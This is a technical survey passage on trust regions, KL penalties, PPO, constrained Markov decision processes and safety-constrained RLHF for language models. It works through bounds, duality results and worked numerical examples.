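Language-model training usually doesn't discount later tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes C infinite and derives replacement bounds for finite-length responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the classical error bounds grow with the square of the response length. Its best alternative bound grows linearly with length but depends on the largest divergence at any token. The paper's method excludes a whole response from the update if it violates the trust region.

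### Proximal policy optimization

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop both the theoretical penalty and the hard constraint. Let w be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the previous one, and let A be the action's advantage. The main version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximizes the average of

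min( w A, clip(w, 1 − c, 1 + c) A ),

where clip restricts w to the stated range and c is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still earns nothing. This removes the incentive for a larger change but doesn't prevent one, because updates for other samples change the same network. Even if every token's ratio stayed below 1.2, a 500-token response could become exp(91) times as likely in one update.

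A second version subtracts a KL penalty measured from the previous policy. It doubles the coefficient when an update's divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target, and halves it when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. The researchers compared the versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result:

| Limit on each update | Average score, range over settings |
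|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Clipping | 0.70 to 0.82 |

These scores measure reward, not the size of the updates. Zentner, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* that a single PPO update can be arbitrarily large. After each round, their method checks the divergence at every state in the batch and takes extra gradient steps until every state is within the limit. In one task this added 5 to 10 steps to the usual 160. Without the check, average reward was higher on most tasks, but some runs did poorly because the divergence exceeded the limit.

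Clipping has similar problems in language models. In *QUATRO*, Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that clips ratios for whole responses. When they raised the learning rate tenfold or reused each batch for several updates, training became unstable and the share of clipped samples rose sharply. Clipped samples have no gradient, so they cannot move the policy back toward the previous one. Their method solves the KL-budget problem separately for each prompt, with the previous policy as the anchor, and estimates the multiplier from a batch of responses. Training with this method was more stable under the same changes.

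### A safety constraint on every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), add a limit d on total discounted cost. Each update maximizes the surrogate reward while keeping a similar surrogate for the cost below d and the average KL divergence from the previous policy below δ. If the update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

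d + sqrt(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

In each state, the new policy has an average cost advantage relative to the previous policy. ε_C is the largest absolute value of this average over all states.

At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the extra term is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the extra term to 1 with the same ε_C would require a δ of about 0.0000005. Smaller updates usually reduce ε_C too, which helps somewhat. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which proves similar bounds for a related constraint, warns that its bounds loosen as γ approaches 1 and do not account for estimation errors.

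The violations that Achiam and colleagues observed were far smaller than the bound allows. They trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10, while the bound's extra term would be about 560 with γ = 0.995 and ε_C = 0.1. In the two simplest environments, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit, and in the other three CPO satisfied the constraint approximately. Most of their learning curves show a padded cost, which adds the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. They describe CPO without padding as nearly satisfying the constraint.

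Another experiment used a fixed penalty on cost to train a four-legged robot to run in a circle. A coefficient of 1 led to very high costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced a policy that never learned to earn any reward.

CPO did worse in later comparisons. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), it exceeded the cost limit in all four test tasks, which the paper attributes to approximation errors. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) reports significant violations on another four-legged robot task. Both papers propose competing methods, but the first notes that earlier researchers found the same problem.

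CPO's guarantee does not weaken over repeated updates, because CPO compares the current cost with the same limit d each time. Its trust region, however, is centered on the previous policy and so moves with each update.

### How small updates add up

Suppose that each round of training solves a penalized problem exactly, with the previous policy as the anchor, and then resets the anchor to the result. Each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. After T rounds,

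π_T is proportional to π_ref exp(T r/β),

which is the tilted optimum for a single penalty of β/T measured from the original reference. Ten resets at β = 1 therefore match one penalty at β = 0.1. In the 1% example, the model is correct 2.7% of the time after one round and 99.6% after ten.

The divergences logged during training can hide this movement. In the example, each round moves the policy at most 0.125 nats, and the ten divergences add up to only 0.49 nats, yet the final policy is 4.56 nats from the reference. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so many small steps in the same direction can produce a total divergence much larger than the sum of the individual ones. If the reward is normally distributed, 100 such updates of 0.01 nats each take the policy 100 nats from where it started.

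Limits on rare harms weaken in the same way. With rewards between 0 and 1, one round at β = 1 can make a harmful output at most 2.7 times as likely, but ten rounds can make it up to 22,000 times as likely, the same limit as one round at β = 0.1.

### Coverage collapse

Resets can make good policies much easier to find. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, can make the best responses extremely rare during training, even while average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse.

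To see how it can start, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, a second has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and many rare responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining 20%. The network computes a score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent changes each score at a rate equal to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward is 0.74, so the best response's score rises at a rate of 0.052 and the second's at 0.096. The best response loses probability because its score rises more slowly than the probability-weighted average rate, which is about 0.068. Under an exact tilt it would gain probability, because its reward is above average.

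For any target reward shortfall ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt in which this effect becomes severe. The original model gives a best response at least one time in six. During training, the probability of a best response falls to about exp(−c/√ε) for some constant c, and recovery takes longer as this probability shrinks. If c were 1, this would be about 1 in 22,000 for ε = 0.01. By contrast, 26 samples from the original model would include a best response 99% of the time.

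The result holds with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength toward the original model. β must be small, of order ε, to allow a nearly optimal reward, but a small β does little to restore lost responses. At β = 0.01, the penalty adds the equivalent of only 0.07 to the reward of a response that has become 1,000 times rarer than in the original model. The gradient is also proportional to the response's current probability, so recovery is slow.

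Coverage collapse is a failure of optimization. The tilted optimum still favors the best responses, and theorems for learners that compute the tilted policy exactly still hold. But a bound on ε for such a learner does not show that gradient training will reach the same ε in a reasonable time. The construction also changes with the target, so it is a worst case and does not show how often collapse happens in practice.

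### Reference resets

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty and repeatedly reset its anchor to the latest policy. Each round then has a nearby target that is relatively easy to reach. Let p be the probability that the original model gives a best response, and let C be the average of 1/p over prompts. After T rounds, the remaining loss in reward is at most

β log(2C) / T,

provided that each new policy is within 1/(64 C T² log(eT)) nats of that round's tilted optimum. This is close to the linear bound for a penalty of β/T.

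The accuracy requirement is strict. With C = 100, β = 1 and ten rounds, each round needs a penalized suboptimality below about 0.0000005, and the guarantee still allows a loss of 0.53. The theorem also guarantees that every intermediate policy gives a best response at least half as often as the original model. This second guarantee covers at least 72% of prompts for ten rounds and 82% for a thousand.

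For a simplified PPO without clipping, the number of gradient steps grows at most as 1/ε³, rather than exponentially in 1/√ε as in the REINFORCE construction. Huang and colleagues prove similar results for methods modeled on those used to train the Kimi language models. These complete guarantees assume that the policy and reward are simple functions of fixed features and that each response is a single choice. Real training often takes only one to four gradient steps per round, which may be too few to solve each round's problem as accurately as the guarantees require.

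### The weaker tie to the original model

Resets make a higher reward reachable under a strong penalty, but they also allow the policy to exploit errors in the reward. In the three-response case from the first section, the proxy wrongly ranks response C highest. Repeating the exact update at β = 0.1 gives:

| Rounds | Proxy reward | True acceptability | Probability of C | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
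|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 45% | 0.13 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 69% | 0.12 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% | 0.08 | 3.05 |

Each round's policy is optimal for that round's penalized objective, and the updates get smaller. A developer who tracked only proxy reward and divergence from the previous policy would see steady improvement. But true acceptability peaks after one round and is below its starting level by the third.

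Developers can limit this drift by anchoring each update to both the previous policy and the reference. Lee and colleagues show that combining their per-prompt trust region with a KL penalty to the pretrained model gives an optimum that is a weighted geometric average of the trust-region solution and that model. Suppose we repeat such an update with a fixed coefficient β₁ on divergence from the previous policy and β on divergence from the reference. The policy then converges to the ordinary tilted optimum at β, which limits both its total drift and its reward, however many rounds follow. With β₁ = 1 and β = 0.1, the log probability ratios between the policy and the reference reach 61% of their final size after 10 rounds and 99% after 50.

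### Training without a fixed-reference penalty

Some recent recipes for reasoning models keep clipping around the previous policy but drop the penalty to the original model. Huang and colleagues cite Open-Reasoner-Zero and a recent Olmo model as examples. According to Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, developers do this because a strict penalty keeps models from moving far enough to develop new reasoning behavior. They measured the effect by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO:

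| Model | Math accuracy (MATH) | Factual accuracy (TruthfulQA) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| Trained without it | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Dropping the penalty doubled the gain in math but made the model less factual and less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to rewards that depend only on the final answer, which reinforce or discourage every token in a response equally.

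Without a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, a bound on each update limits the model's total distance from the original only if the number of updates is also limited. Clipping does not reliably bound even a single update. Developers can still measure the finished model's divergence from the original and apply the coin-flip bound to it.

Li and colleagues propose a compromise that penalizes the current policy's divergence from a mixture, which gives weight α to the current policy and the rest to the reference. They report that it matches the math gains of unpenalized training while keeping the original model's factual accuracy and calibration. This divergence never exceeds log(1/α), which is 0.22 nats per token at α = 0.8, so the penalty can't block a useful but unfamiliar step. The same bound weakens protection against rare harms. For a single choice at α = 0.8, a policy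 can produce a harmful output about 4% of the time with a divergence of 0.001 nats, even if the reference never produces that output, whereas the ordinary KL divergence would be infinite.

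## Constrained decision processes: what a zero duality gap does and does not give

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually starts from a constrained Markov decision process. This is an ordinary decision process, with states, actions and rewards, plus a cost for each action in each state and a limit d on the expected total cost. A delivery robot, for example, might have to finish its route quickly while spending little time near people. The problem is

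maximize E_π[total reward] subject to E_π[total cost] ≤ d,

where both totals are discounted by a factor of γ per step. As with a KL budget, developers can move the limit into the objective by training on reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the multiplier. A well-known theorem states that at the best λ, the two problems have the same optimal value. It does not follow that training at that λ produces a policy within the limit.

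### Occupancy measures

Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for going right twice, and going left ends the episode with no reward. Always going right earns 1 and always going left earns 0, but going right with probability 0.5 at each step earns 0.25 on average, less than the 0.5 midpoint of the two.

The problem becomes linear if we describe a policy by its occupancy measure,

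ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which is the discounted share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s. The expected total reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a). The total cost has the same form. Nonnegative numbers ρ(s,a) are the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when they satisfy a flow equation for every state,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_s',a' P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a'),

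where μ is the distribution of starting states. The objective, the limit and the flow equations are all linear in ρ, so with finitely many states and actions, finding the best policy is a linear program. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, credit this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. To get the policy back, divide ρ(s,a) by the total for state s.

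In the example, averaging the occupancy measures of "always right" and "always left" gives a policy that goes right half the time at the first step and always at the second. It earns half the reward, which is the average of what the two original policies earn.

Without a constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. With a constraint, the best policy can require randomness and depend on how often episodes start in each state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can take a risk that earns 1 and uses one unit of safety margin, or do nothing. In the second, it always earns 1 and gains one unit of margin. The average margin must not be negative. If 75% of episodes start in the first state, the best policy takes the risk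 there a third of the time. If 60% do, the best policy takes it two thirds of the time, which would violate the constraint if 75% of episodes started there.

### The zero-duality-gap theorem

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which is Slater's condition. They prove that the best reward within the limit then equals

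min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of ( E_π[total reward] − λ ( E_π[total cost] − d ) ).

Under Slater's condition, the duality gap is zero because the best reward is a concave function of the limit. For example, averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for limits of 0.2 and 0.4 gives a policy that meets a limit of 0.3 and earns the average of their rewards. The best reward for a limit of 0.3 is therefore at least that average.

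The result also holds with a KL penalty. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves it for an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy. Any other fixed reference that gives every action some probability changes the objective only by a term linear in ρ, so the same proof works. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap is zero even for deterministic policies if the states are continuous and no single state ever has positive probability. In finite problems, deterministic policies can fall short of the optimum.

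Neural networks can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies ε-universal if it can match any policy's action probabilities with a total error of at most ε in every state. For such a family, the dual problem's optimal value falls short of the best reward of any policy by at most

(B₀ + λ_ε B) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B bound the reward and cost of one step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit.

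The paper states this bound for discounted totals, but it is valid only for averages per step. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips into a dead end, and the safest policy in the family still has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. Then ε is 0.02. At γ = 0.99, the best discounted total falls from 100 to about 50, while the formula allows a loss of only 2. The average per step falls from 1 to 0.5, which is within the bound of 2, but a bound that large is uninformative here. With λ_ε = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 per step requires an ε of 0.00005.

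In a small test, Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, while avoiding the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the longer route. When they grouped states so that the policy could distinguish fewer of them, the duality gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned a successful policy.

### Equal values without a policy

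A single prompt with two responses is enough to separate the optimal value from the optimal policy. Response A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, response B has a reward and cost of 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3. If q is the probability of A, the reward and the cost both equal q. The best policy therefore answers A 30% of the time and earns 0.3. The Lagrangian is

q − λ(q − 0.3) = (1 − λ) q + 0.3 λ.

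When λ is below 1, the maximizer always answers A, and the maximum is 1 − 0.7λ. When λ is above 1, it always answers B, and the maximum is 0.3λ. The lowest maximum, at λ = 1, is 0.3, which equals the best reward within the limit. But at λ = 1 the coefficient of q is zero, so every policy maximizes the Lagrangian, including the one that always answers A. The multiplier therefore gives the right value but does not determine the policy. At λ = 0.99, the dual value is 0.307, which is nearly correct, but the only maximizer has a cost of 1.

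Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policies of the constrained problem are among the maximizers of the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. The maximizers can also include many other policies, and they argue that this is common. Maximizing the Lagrangian with the multiplier fixed is an unconstrained problem, so it always has a deterministic solution. When the constrained problem requires a random policy, as it often does, that policy and the deterministic one must have the same Lagrangian value.

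Their own example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as possible at a point between them. From that point it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the two options with equal probability at every step is optimal. But no weighted reward for time spent in each place makes this policy better than every policy that violates the time requirements. If the point between has the highest weight, the agent spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one region has the highest weight, the agent never leaves it. If all three weights are equal, every policy is optimal, including those that violate the requirements.

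The same four researchers wrote the 2019 paper, which had called the constrained and weighted problems equivalent. They are equivalent in their optimal values.

### Choosing one policy with a KL penalty

A KL penalty removes the ties. In the two-response example, let the reference policy choose A and B equally often and set β = 0.1. For each λ, the only maximizer is the tilted optimum for reward minus λ times cost:

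q(λ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(1 − λ)/β ) ).

Setting q = 0.3 gives λ = 1 + β log(0.7/0.3), or about 1.085. Exact training at this multiplier produces a policy that meets the limit.

The multiplier has to be accurate, though. Differentiating the formula gives

dq/dλ = −q(1 − q)/β.

At q = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the cost changes by 2.1 per unit of λ, and the rate rises to 2.5 at q = 0.5. The effect of an error of 0.1 in λ depends heavily on β:

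| β | λ that meets the limit | Cost if λ is 0.1 too low | Cost if λ is 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.847 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.085 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 |

A strong penalty does not reduce reward here, because the limit alone determines q. It usually would if there were more responses to choose from, so developers have to weigh lost reward against sensitivity to λ.

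For a single response and any cost function, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the cost's variance under the tilted optimum, divided by β. If the cost lies between 0 and 1, this rate is at most 1/(4β). For problems with many steps, one constraint and an entropy bonus with coefficient β, Lu and colleagues prove an upper bound of 1/(β(1 − γ)³), which is a million divided by β at γ = 0.99.

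Limits on rare harms are less sensitive, in absolute terms, to errors in the multiplier λ. If A is a harmful response that may occur at most once in a million responses, the required λ at β = 0.1 is 2.38. Setting λ 0.1 too low raises the rate by a factor of about e, to 2.7 in a million.

With the penalty, a nearly optimal dual value also says something about the policy. Let Δ be the amount by which the dual value at λ exceeds its minimum, and suppose that the optimal policy uses the whole cost limit. By the suboptimality identity, Δ equals β times the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the maximizer at λ. Pinsker's inequality then gives, for a cost between 0 and 1,

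| cost at λ − d | ≤ sqrt( Δ/(2β) ).

In the example, a λ that is 0.1 too low gives Δ = 0.0116 and a bound of 0.24, which is almost exactly the actual error. Lu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for many-step problems.

Inexact training adds a second error. Even if the chosen λ is exactly right, falling short of the best penalized objective at that λ by ε can raise the cost, as it can other averages, by up to sqrt(ε/(2β)).

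### Averages that meet the limit

Most algorithms look for λ during training. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (cost − d) ),

where η is a step size. Suppose we run this on the two-response example without a KL penalty, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1, and find the best policy exactly in each round. The policy always answers A for the first 15 rounds, until λ passes 1. It then switches back and forth, with about three rounds of A for every seven of B. After 1,000 rounds, it has answered A in 310 of them, so the average cost is 0.31. Every individual round has a cost of 0 or 1.

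The average cost meets the limit in the long run because each update adds at least η times the excess cost to λ, so the total excess is at most λ/η. If λ stays bounded, the average excess over T rounds shrinks as 1/T. The standard guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to this average, or to a mixture policy that picks a past policy at random. Lu and colleagues object that a mixture requires storing every past policy and meets the limit only on average over the random choice. In the example, a developer who draws one policy and deploys it has a 31% chance of getting the one that always answers A. Drawing a new policy for each response would fix this.

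Bai and colleagues get a single policy by averaging occupancy measures and then dividing as above. This is practical only when a table can hold every state and action. They also tighten the limit slightly during training so that the averaged solution meets the original limit exactly. Their method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best reward.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the switching deliberately. In training, the policy receives λ along with the state and learns what to do for every value of λ. In deployment, the system keeps updating λ from the costs it observes, so λ records how far behind the agent is on each requirement. They prove that the long-run average costs then meet every limit with probability 1 and that the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far one step's cost can be from its limit. They assume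 Slater's condition and unbiased cost estimates.

In a test of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee depends on continuing to update λ, so it doesn't hold if developers stop at some round and deploy that round's policy with λ fixed.

### Violations that cancel

Long-run averages suit requirements such as energy use, where low use on one day makes up for excess on another, but they are poorly suited to preventing crashes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can have zero regret by the usual measure while being unsafe in every second episode, because a very safe episode cancels an unsafe one. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguished this weak measure, which allows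 "error cancellations", from a strong one that counts only the violations.

For the 1,000 rounds above, the signed violations add up to 10 and the strong measure is 217. The signed total stays near 10 however long the run continues, but the strong total grows by about 0.21 per round.

Several algorithms now have guarantees in the strong sense. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) bounds both regret and violations over K episodes by about √K, although the 2024 paper describes that algorithm as computationally inefficient. The 2024 algorithm adds an entropy bonus and a quadratic term in λ. It is the first efficient primal-dual method whose strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

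For contextual bandits, *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves bounds of order √T on regret and constraint violation without cancellation. The paper also uses duality to show that a policy that exceeds the cost limit can beat the best permitted reward by at most the optimal multiplier times its excess cost. The regret bound grows as the margin in Slater's condition shrinks, but the violation bound does not.

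A √T bound still allows serious violations. Ignoring constants, it permits a total violation of 100 over 10,000 rounds, which could be 100 rounds that each exceed the limit by 1.

### Guarantees for the final policy

A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy that training ends with. Regularization makes one possible because the policy then changes smoothly with λ. In the penalized two-response example, suppose each round finds the exact maximizer for the current λ. Near the right multiplier, an update multiplies the error in λ by

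1 − η q(1 − q)/β.

With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.79, so the error shrinks a thousandfold in about 30 rounds. With β = 0.001 and the same η, the factor is −20, so each update overshoots and the oscillation returns. It returns unless η is below about 0.0095. A weaker penalty therefore needs more and smaller steps.

The rates below are for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. They omit logarithmic factors except in the second row:

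| Method | Updates to come within ε | At ε = 0.01, before constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | 21 |
| Lu and colleagues, solving for the policy at each λ | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per λ | 1/ε^3.5 | 10 million |

The optimistic method, which predicts the next gradient before taking each step, has by far the best rate in ε. But its constant depends on the problem and could be very large, and the theorem assumes that the process can start in any state and that all optimal policies share the same state-visitation frequencies. Lu and colleagues need neither assumption, but their one-step method requires a good initial policy. Ding and colleagues analyze a single constraint, and Müller and colleagues extend the regularized approach to several.

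Lu and colleagues tested their one-step method on a problem equivalent to the two-response example. Over 1,000 iterations, their method converged, while an unregularized primal-dual method kept oscillating. Their method regularizes λ as well as the policy, by adding (μ/2)λ² to the dual problem. At its solution, the cost exceeds the limit by μλ, which is about 0.01 with their setting of μ = 0.01.

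Training with a stricter limit can remove such an excess. Ding and colleagues prove that with a suitable margin, the final policies of both their methods meet the original limit exactly. The reward falls by roughly the optimal multiplier times the margin, so lowering the limit from 0.30 to 0.29 in the example reduces the reward by 0.01.

These guarantees become much harder to obtain once a policy has to generalize across states. For policies that are simple functions of fixed features, Lu and colleagues require an approximation error of order ε⁴, or about 10⁻⁸ for ε = 0.01. The corresponding result by Ding and colleagues requires an error of order ε⁸.

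## Safety constraints in language-model training

Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF) applies the constrained problem from the previous section to language models. The cost function is itself a model, trained on human judgments of harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started from a strict requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. With the KL penalty written out, the problem is

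maximize E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) subject to E_π[c] ≤ 0.

### The learned cost and the KL term

Crowdworkers compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. They also label each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and the cost model learns from the harmfulness comparisons and the labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, where a response is equally likely to be labeled safe or unsafe. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with cost c gets an unsafe label with probability 1/(1 + exp(−c)), so the cost is the log-odds of that label. A cost of 5 means a 99.3% chance of an unsafe label, and a cost of −10 means a 0.005% chance.

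Dai and colleagues alternate between improving the policy with PPO and updating the multiplier λ. Following Safe RLHF, the implementation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) subtracts β times the log probability ratio from each token's reward and adds it to each token's cost. Reward minus λ times cost then has a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ), which changes whenever λ does, so a theorem that assumes a fixed KL coefficient doesn't directly apply.

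This also limits how far the multiplier λ can reduce harmful responses. The exact optimum weights each response by exp((r − λc)/(β(1 + λ))), which approaches exp(−c/β) as λ grows. With a 0-or-1 cost, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = 1, no value of λ reduces the odds of a harmful response below 37% of their value under the reference policy. The limit is less severe for learned costs, which span a much wider range.

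### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid retraining the model each time λ changes. For a cost limit d, the dual function has a closed form:

D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_π_ref[ exp( (r − λc)/β ) ] ] + λd.

It contains only averages over the reference policy, so developers can estimate it before any training. Its slope is d minus the expected cost of the tilted optimum for r − λc. The method has four steps:

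1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. For a trial λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β), normalize the weights for each prompt, and compute the weighted average cost. This estimates what the tilted optimum would cost.
3. Raise λ if the average is above the limit and lower it if the average is below, stopping at zero.
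4. Train the model once, using r − λc as the reward.

In the two-response example from the previous section, a sample with equal numbers of A and B gives the correct multiplier, 1.085, without any training.

Huang and colleagues state the limit as a minimum improvement over the reference model's average safety score, where the safety score is the negative of the cost. Like rewards, safety scores can be learned from comparisons only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, but this constant cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

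They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that often gives unsafe answers, using the cost model from Safe RLHF. They estimated λ for eight required improvements between −1.4 and 5.4, using 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. They then trained a model at each λ using DPO on artificial preferences generated from r − λc. The predicted improvements were close to the measured ones, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. About 600 prompts gave a stable λ, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt the estimate was too large, especially for strict limits. This is probably because the weighted sample can't include responses safer than the ones drawn, so the method underestimates how much a given λ would reduce the cost.

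### What the primal-dual theorems bound

Other methods keep updating λ during training. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, modify DPO so that it needs no separate reward model. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, adapt the optimistic method from the previous section to language models. Their theorems and that of Huang and colleagues bound different quantities:

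| Method | Reward | Cost | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Penalized, true reward | True expected cost | Exact optimum for the estimated models |
| Du and colleagues | Penalized, true reward | True expected cost | Random choice among all rounds |
| Li and colleagues | Indirectly, through KL from the optimum for learned rewards | Indirectly, for learned costs | Final policy |

In the first theorem, the loss in the penalized objective is proportional to the reward model's root-mean-square error, and the excess cost is proportional to the cost model's. Both errors are averages over pairs of responses from the reference policy. The theorem's statement omits the constants, which must account for coverage. For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the tilted optimum can make a response up to exp((1 + λ)/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the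 general bound from the section on coverage therefore allows the error to grow by a factor of 22,000.

The theorem also assumes that the cost model's estimate for the true constrained optimum is within the limit. Du and colleagues object that developers can't easily verify this. The assumption is needed because the method maximizes the estimated objective only over policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. Without it, the same argument still gives a guarantee relative to any of those policies.

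The bound in the theorem by Du and colleagues adds an optimization error of order 1/√K after K rounds, an error from estimating each policy's cost with human labels, and coverage terms. The coverage terms depend on how well the data cover policies that include the constrained optimum and the average over all the policies that training produces. These terms are multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the largest possible reward and cost, and as the square root of the number of prompt-response pairs. For costs with absolute value up to 5, 100 prompts and 1,000 possible responses to each, the cost factor is about 48,000. β does not appear explicitly in the bound, but it affects which policies the data must cover.

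The online version collects new comparisons and no longer depends on the original dataset's coverage. Its bound still contains the square root of the number of prompt-response pairs divided by K, so the example would need far more than 100,000 rounds of data collection and training.

The experiments used a simpler procedure. One version kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another updated it with an existing cost model instead of new human labels. Starting from Alpaca-7B, both outperformed the other methods on TruthfulQA prompts when scored by reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, the third-round Safe RLHF model did better, but it required training three models instead of two.

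Li and colleagues bound the KL divergence of the final policy from the constrained optimum, with the optimum as the first argument. The bound shrinks geometrically with the number of updates. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a bound on both unpenalized reward and cost, as measured by the learned models. Bounding true reward and true cost would again require coverage.

For neural networks, Li and colleagues add a term for inexact updates, multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which each update shrinks the error. If ρ is 0.99, the multiplier can reach 200. The term also depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to any allowed response, which is extremely small for long texts.

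Their demonstration is a version of the two-response example with β = 0.05. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, the ordinary method oscillated and the optimistic one converged. But a linear approximation near the solution shows that ordinary simultaneous updates also converge if the step size for λ is below about 0.24. The language-model experiment also used step sizes chosen to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method met the cost limit and earned more reward, which supports the claim that it is more robust to large steps.

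### A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average over training rounds, and that developers can't deploy an average of large models. They also object to the tuning that a changing multiplier requires. They instead maximize

E_π[r] − λ max( E_π[c] − d, 0 ),

where λ stays fixed and a policy pays only for the part of its average cost above the limit.

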